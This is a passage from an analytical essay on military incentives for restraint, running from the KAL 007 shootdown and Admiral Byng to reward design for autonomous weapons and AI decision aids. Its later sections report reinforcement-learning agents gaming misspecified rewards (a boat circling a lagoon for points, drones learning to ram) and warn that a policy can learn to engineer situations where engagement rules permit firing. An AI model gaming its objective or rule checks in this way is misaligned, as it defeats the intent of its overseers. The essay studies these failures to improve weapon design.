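The formula predicts such a hurried attempt at identification when F is small. Darkness and a gap in the radar coverage also contributed to the hurry. Commanders had also restricted the fighters' fuel, reportedly because they feared that pilots with full tanks would defect to Japan, and this left the pilots less time to look.

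The Soviets thought they were chasing an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane that had been nearby. If they had been right, letting it go would have given the United States some intelligence but killed no one. The blame for missing an intruder was far greater than the harm the intruder could do, and the shootdown did the Soviet Union great harm. The United States used it to argue for higher military spending and pressed other countries to deny landing rights to the Soviet airline Aeroflot. Each government thought the episode confirmed its worst beliefs about the other.

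We don't know for certain what Soviet officers learned from the aftermath. Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the Far East military district and, in Lepingwell's view, almost certainly took part in the decision, was later promoted to command the air-defence forces. But History.com's *Korean Airlines flight shot down by Soviet Union* reports that several officials responsible for air defence in the region lost their jobs or rank. The two accounts are compatible if the punishments fell on junior officers. The lesson would also depend on the reason for the punishments, because dismissing an officer for shooting down an airliner would raise the threshold for firing, while dismissing him for letting it cross Kamchatka would lower it.

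On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a light aircraft from Helsinki to Moscow and landed beside Red Square. Radar operators tracked him and a fighter pilot saw him, but nobody fired. After 1983 the Soviet command had reportedly restricted firing on civilian aircraft, which would have raised F. Caution may not fully explain the restraint, because controllers along the route also mistook his aircraft for friendly ones. For those controllers p was low, so they would have held fire at almost any threshold.

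Rust's flight hurt nobody, but Mikhail Gorbachev dismissed the defence minister and replaced the head of the air-defence forces with Tretyak. Lepingwell reads Soviet articles from the time as implying that the main error was failing to stop the flight. Many historians think Gorbachev used the flight as an excuse to remove opponents of his reforms. An officer on radar duty the next week had no way of knowing that, and would reasonably have concluded that missing an intruder was the more dangerous mistake.

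### Admiral Byng and his connections

The eighteenth-century British navy went through a similar swing. At the battle of Toulon in 1744, Admiral Thomas Mathews attacked before his line of ships had formed, while his deputy, Richard Lestock, hung back. Courts martial dismissed Mathews and acquitted Lestock. Twelve years later, when Admiral John Byng was trying to relieve a British garrison besieged by the French on Minorca, his flag captain suggested leaving the line to reach the enemy. According to testimony at Byng's trial, Byng refused and mentioned what had happened to Mathews.

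HistoryNet recounts that several of Byng's ships, including his own, never came within effective range. The battle killed 38 French and 45 British. Byng consulted his senior captains, decided there was nothing to gain by continuing, and withdrew. The garrison later surrendered. A court martial convicted him of failing to do his utmost. The revised Articles of War allowed no penalty but death, and a firing squad executed him in March 1757. Voltaire joked that the English killed an admiral from time to time to encourage the others.

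Voth and Xu, in *Encouraging Others*, test whether Byng's execution made other officers fight better. They find that men related to Byng performed markedly better in battle after his death. Using records of 963 courts martial, they find that captains connected to a convicted officer also improved sharply after the sentence. But officers who had other important connections improved little, either after Byng's execution or after other severe sentences. They conclude that losing an influential connection drove the effect.

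If fear of execution had been the main reason, well-connected officers should have improved too, unless they thought their friends would save them. The historian N.A.M. Rodger, whom Massie quotes in The Spectator, thinks officers had believed something like that. He thinks they concluded from the aftermath of Toulon that misconduct was safe with support in high places, until Byng's death changed their minds. On either reading, the punishment mattered because it changed what officers could expect from their patrons. Such a punishment should therefore have a weaker effect in a force that promotes mainly on merit.

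The study measures how well captains fought in declared wars, when the Admiralty wanted them to attack. It gives no reason to think that harsher punishment would make anyone better at telling an enemy from a neutral. Punishing a failure to fight raises M and leaves F unchanged, as the Soviet criticism did in 1983. The navy also had incentives other than punishment. Allen (2002), in *British Navy Rules*, argues that a wider set of rules gave British captains better reasons to fight than their opponents had.

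### A medal for holding fire

In April 2010 Major General Nick Carter, the British officer commanding NATO troops in southern Afghanistan, proposed recognising soldiers for "courageous restraint". The U.S. Naval Institute's blog quoted a report that General Stanley McChrystal, the overall commander, was considering how to do it. The idea fitted McChrystal's 2009 directive, which, according to the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, restricted air strikes on residential compounds and required commanders to weigh the immediate military advantage of a strike against the long-term harm from civilian casualties. The award would have added a reward for restraint to a policy that already gave more weight to the harm from using force.

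McChrystal's spokesman said that holding fire at risk to oneself could take as much discipline and courage as acts that already earned medals for valour (CNN, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *"Courageous Restraint" Medal*, 2010). A Washington Times editorial (2010) attacked a proposed medal for such restraint, saying it implied that American troops had a natural urge to slaughter civilians. Soldiers and experts interviewed by the reporter Sara Carter worried that it would embolden the enemy and confuse troops. The command shelved the idea within weeks, and Snopes (2010) found that nobody had received such a medal.

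The most serious objection was that restraint gets soldiers killed. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2010) predicted that the first awards would probably be posthumous, because the clearest cases would involve enemies firing from behind civilians. It cited the 24 Pakistani soldiers whom Somali gunmen killed in this way in 1993. The wider rules drew the same complaint. Truthdig's *'Courageous Restraint' Questioned* reported that Britain's top general in Afghanistan had questioned them after soldiers protested. June 2010 was the deadliest month of the war so far for NATO troops, but thousands of extra American troops were arriving and moving into contested districts, so the deaths don't show that the rules were responsible. The 2009 directive also kept the right of self-defence.

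Even so, the objection points to a real flaw in the award. It would have honoured soldiers for holding fire "even at risk to themselves", so soldiers in greater danger would have had a stronger case for a medal. An officer who avoids the choice by approaching from another route has served the policy better but has nothing to put in a citation. Someone also has to decide whether holding fire was right, because a soldier who lets a suicide bomber pass after misreading the signs may have been just as brave as one who was right to hold fire.

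Commending units for how they handle a whole encounter would avoid some of these problems. A patrol could be commended for keeping its distance, giving a warning, calling for a second opinion and getting everyone home, whether or not it eventually fired. Critics of the restraint medal said that existing decorations could serve the purpose, and they were probably right. A separate medal also makes restraint look different from soldiering, which invites ridicule.

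### Civilian deaths and later attacks

Supporters of restraint could answer the charge that it cost soldiers' lives by pointing to evidence that harming civilians led to more clashes. In 2010 Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro published a working paper on civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. For Afghanistan they used data on some 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes, and compared districts that had previously followed similar trends in violence. PRI (2013) reported their finding that each incident in which NATO forces harmed civilians led to an average of six more clashes with insurgents. Condra and colleagues later cut that estimate to about one more clash over the following six weeks.

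Whether restraint makes troops safer can depend on which estimate is right. Suppose each clash kills 0.02 soldiers on average. Avoiding one such incident saves 0.12 soldiers' lives if it would have led to six clashes, but only 0.02 if it would have led to one. If holding fire adds 0.05 to the expected deaths on the patrol, restraint makes troops safer overall on the first estimate and less safe on the second. Most governments would also value the civilians' lives for their own sake, so restraint may be right on either estimate.

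In Iraq, Condra and Shapiro found that insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) found a possible reason in declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. People gave less information after those forces accidentally killed civilians, and more after insurgents killed civilians. A force that loses tips finds fewer bombs and makes worse guesses about who is hostile, so one wrongful engagement may make the next more likely.

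Shaver and Shapiro acknowledge contrary evidence from Chechnya, where Jason Lyall found in 2009 that insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled, compared with similar villages it had not shelled. Fear may outweigh anger where a government is willing to shell whole villages. Hard fighting also produces both civilian deaths and further attacks, so the Afghan and Iraqi estimates depend on finding comparable places. All of these studies concern insurgencies, so they offer little guidance on how a neighbouring state would respond to a wrongful engagement at its border.

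Restraint may make troops safer on average, but the soldier who holds fire takes the extra risk, and the benefit may go to the next unit that patrols the road. Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, says that American commanders struggled for years with how much risk their troops should accept to protect civilians. The state can reduce this conflict between protecting troops and protecting civilians by counting later attacks when it sets the penalty for a wrongful engagement. It should also count possible political losses. After an air strike killed ten civilians in 2013, for example, Afghanistan's president barred his own forces from calling in foreign air strikes on residential areas.

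### How to review a decision

Outcome-blind review applies the promotion audit's rule, that reviewers don't know how a decision turned out, to single incidents. Someone outside the panel collects the records and removes everything from after the decision. Each reviewer then separately estimates p, notes what else the officer could have done to identify the contact, and compares the estimate with the threshold the government wants. The panel should see a mix of cases in which crews fired and cases in which they held fire, with both good and bad outcomes.

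In theory, a force could judge officers only by results and still get the right threshold if it kept F and M in the right ratio. The Soviet and British cases suggest that it won't keep that ratio, because each scandal changes the penalties. Reviewing the decision instead of the result avoids this problem. Under such a review, an officer who fires at a p of 0.2 when the threshold is 0.5 has made a mistake even if the contact turns out to be a bomber.

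The old British navy came close to reviewing decisions regardless of outcome. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1929) says that courts martial once followed every important battle, with an admiral on trial after a defeat and one or more captains after a victory. The article calls many of the charges trivial and says that Nelson ended the habit. A hearing would have carried less disgrace if officers had expected one whatever happened. But the courts knew who had won, and a captain with little to answer for still had to defend himself.

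Reviewers will already know the outcome of a famous disaster, so they can settle their standards on ordinary cases before applying them to it. Ministers may still want to punish someone, as they did when the King and the public were furious with Byng. Compensating victims promptly, without waiting for a finding of fault, might relieve some of that pressure. Outcome-blind review also gives officers a reason to exaggerate p in their reports. When the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's recordings showed it climbing. Whether the cause was stress or something else, reviewers need the recordings as well as the testimony.

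An independent investigation matters because a penalty deters only if the facts are discovered. If a wrongful engagement is discovered with probability d, the officer's expected penalty is dF. With F at 9 and M at 1, the threshold is 0.9 when every case is discovered and 0.5 when only one in nine is. To restore the 0.9 threshold through harsher penalties alone, the force would have to raise F to 81. In Colombia, too, more false positives occurred where courts were weak.

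After the loss of flight 007, the Soviet authorities told Osipovich what to say in interviews and reportedly doctored the transcripts. Their navy found the wreckage and recovered the flight recorders in secret, after planting a false signal in deep water to mislead the American searchers. International investigators could not use the real recordings until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Benvenisti and Cohen compare outsiders who report on a state's troops to fire alarms. An inspector who reports to the commander under investigation is a poor substitute for such outsiders, but one who reports to a different ministry, and whose career the armed forces don't control, has less reason to ignore misconduct.

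Credit for an engagement and the post-tour review of an officer's sector should both wait until the other side has had time to respond. Russia nominated its Black Sea pilots for awards too soon for that, and waiting six months would have done the pilots little harm. Discipline for a missed intruder should also wait, because a dismissal in the first week shifts everyone else's threshold for engaging. If someone is plainly dangerous, a commander can take him off duty immediately without announcing a verdict.

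Whether to reward individuals or groups depends partly on who can stop a mistaken shot. A medal for only the person who fired gives the others in the control room no credit for questioning the identification. A shared award gives them a reason to question it, but it also dilutes the reward and gives the crew a reason to agree on a story afterwards. In 1983 the officers on the ground risked blame if the intruder escaped, but only the pilot could look at it. If the person giving the order has a threshold for firing of 0.1 and the person looking has one of 0.9, the first will usually prevail. It would be better to share credit for the identification across the crew, keep blame for falsifying a report individual, and hold whoever gives the order responsible both for firing wrongly and for letting a real threat escape.

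Near misses happen more often than shootings, so a force can learn from them sooner. In US civil aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An armed force could offer similar protection to a crew that locked a weapon on the wrong aircraft and stopped in time. The protection should exclude cases in which someone fired, because otherwise a quick confession would cancel the penalty F. Reports also have to reach someone who will act on them. An error with the 747's autopilot probably caused flight 007 to stray, and more than a dozen crews had already reported a similar error, according to a study cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

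No one seems to have directly tested how any of these arrangements affects escalation. Outcome-blind review and near-miss reporting look safest to try first, because they change what a force learns even if behavior stays the same.

### Restraint that leaves no trace

A force can't reward crews for each crisis they avoid, because it can't tell which decisions to hold fire avoided one. When a crew fires, there is usually wreckage to show what it hit. If the crew holds fire and the contact attacks, the contact was clearly hostile. But if the crew holds fire and nothing happens, the contact may have been harmless, an enemy testing the crew's reactions, or an attacker who changed his mind. Even when the contact was certainly harmless, the force learns little about what would have followed a shot. If a ship had a thousand uneventful encounters in a year, and firing in five of them would have started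 a crisis, reviewers could not identify those five.

The cases of restraint that become known are unusual. *KAL Flight 007, a Cold War Recollection* (Dinerstein, 2020) recounts that three weeks after flight 007 was shot down, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm. His judgement could be checked within the hour, because real missiles would have landed by then. By his own account, his superiors at first praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date. He became famous only years later. An officer who decides not to fire on an ambiguous patrol boat will probably never find out whether the decision was right.

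A force can still reward good conduct by reviewing a random sample of uneventful encounters. Reviewers would check whether the crew tried to identify the contact, gave a warning and reported accurately, without having to guess whether the crew had prevented a crisis. This would also help distinguish restraint from inattention, since a crew that never noticed the contact would have taken none of these steps.

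Exercises measure a crew's threshold more directly, because the organisers know what each contact is. They could give a crew 100 contacts that look alike, tell it that 20 are hostile, and see what it does. If the government wants a threshold of 0.5, the crew should hold fire every time, because each contact has only a 0.2 chance of being hostile, and 20 attackers will get through. Most umpires would fail that crew, and its next captain would learn to fire on such contacts. Crews may behave differently when nobody can die, so the result won't predict exactly what they would do at sea, but it would show the organisers whether their marking rewards the threshold they asked for.

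## Writing the objective of an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If it learns its behaviour, its engagement threshold comes from the reward function and the simulated encounters used in training, not from fear of blame, and it will have a threshold even if nobody deliberately chose one.

### What published research rewards

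Armed forces publish very little about the objectives of the weapons they field, so outsiders have to rely on research into simulated air combat and wargames. Some of this research has military ties. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator for long-range air combat, and Tan works at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. In the dissertation *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), Black, a US Marine officer, develops wargame agents for training and planning, and hopes AI will eventually speed up battlefield decisions.

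Most of the air-combat reward functions give points for closing on the opponent, gaining a good position, scoring hits and surviving. An untrained agent that flies at random almost never wins, so it learns little from a reward for victory alone. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to victory, a practice called reward shaping. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) and *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) both reward winning and pointing the nose at a nearby enemy, and both deduct points when a missile approaches. Sun and Tan's simulator offers more reward terms, including speed, altitude and missile launches, and users can turn off any term by setting its weight to zero.

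Wargame rewards are similar. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) scores damage to each side and control of cities. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), units on one map earn points for crossing a dry river bed and lose points for retreating, because the researchers wanted them to start the fighting. The researchers dropped that reward on another map so that the same side would defend.

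*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) describes a drone that is rewarded for reaching a target area and penalised for coming within range of enemy sensors. Part of the software predicts the enemy's "intent", which here means only where enemy aircraft will fly next. The reward has no term for how a government might respond to discovering the drone.

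None of thirteen air-combat and wargame papers from 2019 to 2026 describes rewarding or penalising an agent for its opponent's political reaction. The closest is *Playing a Strategy Game with Knowledge-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), whose agent builds a civilisation. The researchers preferred to teach it a peaceful strategy, so they scored a defeat in war differently from a defeat in the race to Alpha Centauri. This scoring reflects how the agent lost but not how its rival responded to its actions.

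These papers are not a systematic sample, and most only test whether an algorithm can learn to win, so there was little reason to model diplomacy. Their reward functions also include no penalty for hitting a neutral. The simulated air battles contain only two sides, so a policy is never trained on contacts that might be airliners.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. An aircraft reduced its opponent's health by pointing its nose at the opponent from within a certain range. Pope, Ide and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's program, which came second, and describe it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023).

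The program had three policies for flying and a fourth that repeatedly chose among them. One flying policy was trained to get behind the opponent. Its reward included a term for relative position that was highest when the aircraft pointed at its opponent from directly behind and lowest when the two met head-on. For the other two flying policies, which the team called shooters, the team replaced this term with one that measured only how closely the nose pointed at the opponent, so aiming from in front scored as well on that term as aiming from behind.

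The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, after the team removed the reward term that discouraged head-on attacks. The team had not added a reward for these attacks, but the shooters learned in training that they could earn points by making them. The shooters lost points when the opponent aimed at them, so they risked a lower score in a head-on pass if the opponent aimed first or better.

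The finished program won all five bouts against a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course, partly by shooting aggressively from head-on and from the side. Safety rules forbid human pilots from making head-on gun attacks in training because of the risk of collision. The rewards for the shooters and for the policy that chose among them had no term for a collision.

This was a success in a contest that scored only damage, but in a real interception, a jet flying straight at another with its nose on the cockpit could easily look like the start of an attack. The trials provide little evidence of how such a program would behave in a real interception, because the aircraft never really fired and the simulator reported the opponent's position without error. Still, Lockheed Martin intended to develop the work for full-size aircraft, and DARPA's wider programme was to end in live flights.

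### When the reward misses its purpose

A reward function is misspecified when a policy can score well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

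In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), a simulated drone is meant to chase an aircraft, lock on and fire its only missile. It earns the success reward only if the missile hits, but it also learned to ram the other aircraft. A likely reason is that the drone lost points at every step for being far away or badly aimed, and ramming stopped the losses by ending the bout.

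*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained aircraft to escape. They survived less well when rewarded at each step for keeping their distance than when only penalised for being shot down, because an aircraft could collect enough points to outweigh the penalty for being destroyed. The paper also adds a term to its fighting reward to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the printed formula gives a larger reward for a kill when the aircraft has used more ammunition. That may be a misprint, but a reviewer should check for this kind of error.

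A reward term can also credit an order regardless of its result. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the agent earns points for ordering attacks on enemy-held squares, even if the attacks do no damage. The paper acknowledges that a policy that earns more of these points does not necessarily win more often. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that the average rewards of its network-defence agents correlated poorly with a separate ground-truth score.

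Shaping doesn't always encourage aggression. The agent in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025), which plays an online strategy game, quickly became aggressive when trained without shaping. After the researchers added rewards for holding more land, troops and castles than the enemy, it avoided unnecessary risks. Caution was an advantage in this game, and the agent won about 72 per cent of its matches against a version trained without those rewards.

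Researchers noticed most of these problems by watching replays or by measuring something other than the reward. It is harder to notice that a reward omits political consequences, because a replay of a well-flown interception looks the same whether or not the shot would have started a war.

### Adding the risk of a wider fight

Suppose that a contact is hostile with probability 0.6. Firing earns 10 if it is hostile and costs 20 if it is not. Holding fire costs 5 if it is hostile and nothing otherwise. On average firing gives

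0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

and holding gives 0.6 × (−5) = −3. A machine trained on these numbers fires.

Now add a chance q that any shot, right or wrong, starts a wider fight costing 100. Firing gives −2 − 100q, which is worse than −3 once q exceeds 1 per cent. For a contact that is hostile with probability p, the machine fires when

p > (20 + 100q)/35.

| Chance that a shot starts a wider fight (q) | Engagement threshold |
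|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.86 |
| 15% | 1.00 |

At 15 per cent or more, the machine never fires, even on a contact that is certainly hostile.

Nobody has the data to determine q. Shots between states outside open war are rare, and the chance that one leads to wider fighting depends on the two governments and on other recent events. If one engineer sets q to 0.5 per cent and another sets it to 2 per cent, the first machine fires at 0.6 and the second holds fire, yet neither engineer could prove the other wrong. Leaving q out has the same effect as setting it to zero, so it is no more neutral than choosing a value.

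Holding fire can also widen a conflict, for instance if the contact then sinks a ship and the government feels bound to retaliate. If holding has a chance h of starting the same wider fight, the machine should hold at 0.6 only when q exceeds h by more than 1 percentage point. Designers who estimate only the danger of firing will make the machine too passive.

The calculation is useful even without a reliable estimate of q. The designer can work out the break-even value and ask officials whether the real risk could plausibly be higher. If the break-even value is 1 per cent and none of them would bet that the risk is lower, the machine should hold.

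### Retaliation after the simulation ends

Even a correct q has little effect if the wider fight starts long after the shot, because the discount factor γ shrinks later penalties. Suppose the machine makes one decision a second and γ is 0.99. A penalty of 100 then counts as 55 if it arrives after a minute and as 0.24 if it arrives after ten minutes. If q is 5 per cent, the expected penalty for a wider fight is 5 when the fight starts at once, and the machine holds fire at 0.6. If the fight starts more than about 160 seconds after the shot, the discounted expected penalty falls below 1 and the machine fires.

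To give half weight to something that happens a day later, γ would have to be about 0.999992. Training would become much harder, because a day's worth of other events would obscure the effect of any one decision. Even a larger γ gives no weight to events after the simulation stops. Pope and colleagues ended each bout after 300 seconds at most, and Li and colleagues ended theirs when the opponent was shot down, so neither simulation covered the period in which a government might respond.

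*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* uses an end-of-game bonus that, according to the paper, discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. The units presumably made such moves because the enemy had no turn left to respond, much as an officer might order a raid in the last month of his tour.

Engineers can avoid the delay by subtracting the expected penalty, 100q, each time the machine fires, instead of waiting for the simulator to produce a war. This works with any discount and any length of bout, but it depends entirely on their estimate of q.

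### Penalties and hard limits

A charge for each shot is the simplest kind of penalty term. If c measures some harm and λ is its price, training uses the reward

r − λc.

In the example, any penalty above 1 per shot makes the machine hold fire when a contact is 60 per cent likely to be hostile. Engineers can add such a penalty to almost any training method, and a reviewer can see what it does. But other rewards can outweigh it. When a contact is 90 per cent likely to be hostile, firing gives 7 and holding gives −4.5, so only a penalty above 11.5 would stop the shot. The government may well want the machine to fire in that case, but if not, a penalty chosen for doubtful contacts won't prevent it from firing.

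Developers may also remove penalties or offset their effects. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an aircraft lost points for shooting down a friendly one. When the researchers also took points from the victim, friendly fire fell but more fights ended in draws. They dropped the victim's penalty, arguing that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. *TABX* (2026), which presents a battle simulator, reports that a penalty for losing often makes agents avoid combat. To discourage this, the simulator counts a battle as lost if both sides have equal health when time runs out.

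Those choices make sense for researchers who want agents that fight. But under such a rule, a peaceful stand-off on a tense border would count as a defeat. A weapons programme that compares versions of a weapon by simulated wins will tend to discard the restrained ones, so it needs to score restraint separately.

A hard limit avoids having to put a price on harm. In a constrained decision process, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, subject to

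expected total of c ≤ d,

where d is the most harm the designer will accept. A common method raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. The designer can then say "no more than one wrongful engagement in so many encounters" without deciding how many points an airliner is worth.

However, the limit usually applies to an average. Suppose every contact is hostile with probability 0.6 and the limit is 0.1 wrongful engagements per contact. Firing on every contact would produce 0.4 wrongful engagements per contact, so the best policy within the limit is to fire on a quarter of the contacts, chosen at random. Its average score is −2.75, which is better than the −3 from always holding fire. But a government would struggle to explain to the families of the dead why the weapon had fired on their aircraft and not on an identical one.

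Designers can prevent this by applying the limit to each decision, for example by blocking the trigger whenever the estimated probability of hostility is below 0.9. That rule fails if the estimate is wrong. With either kind of limit, training makes the weapon meet the limit in simulation, but the simulation may contain no airliners. A limit on the chance of a wider fight again requires a value for q.

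### Aversion to the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk replaces the ordinary average with the average over the worst cases:

CVaR(α) = the mean result in the worst share α of outcomes.

If α is 10 per cent and contacts are hostile with probability 0.6, firing is a mistake 40 per cent of the time, so every outcome in its worst tenth is −20. The worst tenth for holding is −5, so the machine holds even if q is zero. If q is 0.5 per cent, the ordinary average still favours firing, but the worst tenth for firing averages about −24. The method is attractive here because it produces restraint without an accurate q.

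It can also produce far too much restraint. Even with q at zero, this machine would fire only on contacts more than 95 per cent likely to be hostile. At 94 per cent it would hold fire and could let an attacker through, although firing would be much better on average.

Aversion to bad outcomes can instead make the machine more likely to fire if the worst outcome comes from holding. Suppose missing an attacker scores −50 instead of −5, and q is zero. For a contact with a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, firing averages −17 and holding −5. But the worst tenth of outcomes averages −20 for firing and −50 for holding, so a machine that judges actions by their worst tenth fires. A designer worried about losing a ship could build this machine believing that risk aversion made it safer.

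The method also can't account for a catastrophe that never occurs in training. If the simulator never produces a wider war, the worst tenth of its outcomes won't include one.

### Penalties on side effects

Designers can't list everything a weapon should leave alone. A side-effect penalty instead charges the machine for changing the world more than its task requires. One version, attainable utility preservation, uses

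r(s, a) − (μ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and each Qᵢ measures how well the machine could still achieve one of n other goals. The penalty is larger if an action makes those goals much easier or harder to achieve than doing nothing would, and μ sets how heavily such changes are penalized.

Penalising an autonomous weapon for closing off future options seems well suited to limiting escalation. If the weapon follows or warns an aircraft, nearly every other option stays open, including firing a minute later, while shooting the aircraft down closes most of them for good. The penalty therefore favours reversible steps, even in situations the designer didn't foresee.

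But destroying an attacker is both the purpose of the shot and an enormous change. A high μ would stop the machine from defending anything, while a low one might not stop it from firing on a harmless contact. The comparison with doing nothing can also penalise a successful defence, because the survival of a ship that would otherwise have sunk is itself a large change.

The penalty also covers only what the simulator represents. If the simulator has no hotline between the two governments, the weapon isn't penalized for firing when that would cut the hotline off. Researchers have tested these penalties mostly in small artificial games, which are much simpler than a crowded strait.

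### Doubt about the objective and deferring to a human

Engineers can give the machine several candidate objectives, each with a probability, so that it has a reason to ask which one is right. Suppose it assigns equal probability to q = 0 and q = 4 per cent. For a contact that is hostile with probability 0.6, firing gives −2 under the first value and −6 under the second, an average of −4. Holding gives −3 under both, so the machine holds if it decides on its own.

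Now suppose it can ask an officer who knows which value is right. He will fire if q is zero and hold if it is 4 per cent, for an average of −2.5. In general, the value of asking is

E[max(fire, hold)] − max(E[fire], E[hold]),

which here is −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5. The machine should defer as long as the delay costs less than that. If it were certain of its objective, the value would be zero and it would have no reason to ask. The off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, applies the same reasoning to a machine that can let a human switch it off.

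The result depends on the officer being a good judge. A wrong choice loses 1 when q is zero and 3 when q is 4 per cent, so if he chooses wrongly with probability e, the average loss is 2e. Asking him stops being worthwhile once he is wrong more than one time in four. He is also unlikely to know q, and his own threshold for engaging depends on the blame he expects for each mistake. But he can add information the machine lacks, such as news that a neighbour has announced an exercise or that the two foreign ministers are meeting that afternoon.

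Deferral also fails when there is no time to ask or the enemy jams the link, so designers have to choose what the machine does then. If it fires by default, it will fire more readily when its radio breaks, but holding fire by default gives the enemy a good reason to jam it. The machine also won't ask about a wider fight if none of its candidate objectives takes one into account, however many candidates it has.

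### Keeping engagement rules outside the objective

All these remedies rely on training to produce restraint. The alternative is to put the rules of engagement in a separate program that blocks any action the learned policy proposes unless the rules permit it. The rules might forbid firing across a border, on an unidentified aircraft or without an officer's approval, and they would apply no matter how many points the action would earn.

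The best argument for keeping written rules separate from the learned objective is speed. A government can change its rules in an evening, when a truce begins or an ally's aircraft enter the area, but changing a learned objective means retraining the system. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train a single flying policy. Newer computers would be faster, but engineers would still have to test the result. Lawyers and commanders can also read a written rule, while almost nobody can tell from a trained network when the weapon will fire.

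Some published systems already divide the work in this way. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the learned policy decides how to fly and when to request a shot, while fixed logic selects an eligible target and weapon. But hand-written rules don't necessarily limit attacks. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, a learned manager sends groups of units to parts of the map, and the scripts that control individual units attack whenever an enemy comes within range. The manager never orders a shot, but it largely determines which fights take place by choosing where units go.

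The main weakness of relying on outside rules alone is that a policy can learn to create the conditions under which they permit firing. Suppose the rules permit firing only when a contact comes within a certain distance, and the policy receives a reward of 10 for each permitted hit. It can raise its score by flying to places where contacts are likely to come that close, and every shot would still comply with the rules. No published combat paper seems to have tested for this, but the boat in the lagoon shows how readily a policy can learn to exploit such loopholes.

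Applying a rule also requires establishing facts. "Do not fire unless the contact has committed a hostile act" is useful only if the system can recognise a hostile act, which will often require another learned program. Some rules call for judgement, such as weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and nobody knows how to reduce that judgement to a reliable check.

The strongest design probably combines outside rules with a learned objective. The rules should set what the machine may fire on, where and with whose approval. The learned objective should cover flying, tracking and identification, and it should reward the safety of whatever the machine is guarding, with no bonus for hits. It should also penalize every engagement, including permitted ones, so that the policy gains nothing by seeking them out. If the penalty is too high, the machine may learn to stay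 away from the ship it is meant to protect, as the combat-shy agents in the *TABX* simulator avoided battle.

Engineers should train and test the policy with the rules switched on. Otherwise, it could learn to rely on firing and end up in a hopeless position the first time the rules stopped it. They should also count how often the policy creates situations in which the rules allow it to fire, and compare that with a version that gets no reward for hits. If the rewarded version creates many more such situations, the rules aren't containing the effects of the objective.

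## Choosing and instructing an AI decision aid

An AI decision aid leaves the decision to a person, so its effect on escalation depends on what it recommends and on what that person gains or loses by following its advice. Armed forces now use such aids on a large scale, mainly to find targets and sort information. Most published experiments instead test what a language model recommends when asked how a government should act in a crisis.

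### Decision aids in use in 2026

The best-documented aid is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data, marks possible targets and proposes a weapon for each (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). A senior Pentagon official said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in the spring, so the official totals may include people who seldom log in. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so staff may have fewer independent sources to check it against.

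Language models are in use too. Sources told CBS News that American forces were probably using AI programs against Iran, including one from Anthropic (*How the military is using AI in war*). By then, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had ordered the company's technology removed from military operations within six months. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker 2026) describes a newer tool that relies on software agents.

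None of these reports describes a language model advising a government on whether to threaten or start a war. The crisis experiments therefore test a riskier use than any officials have confirmed, although a staff officer with access to a general chatbot could ask it such a question today.

### Where rewards affect the advice

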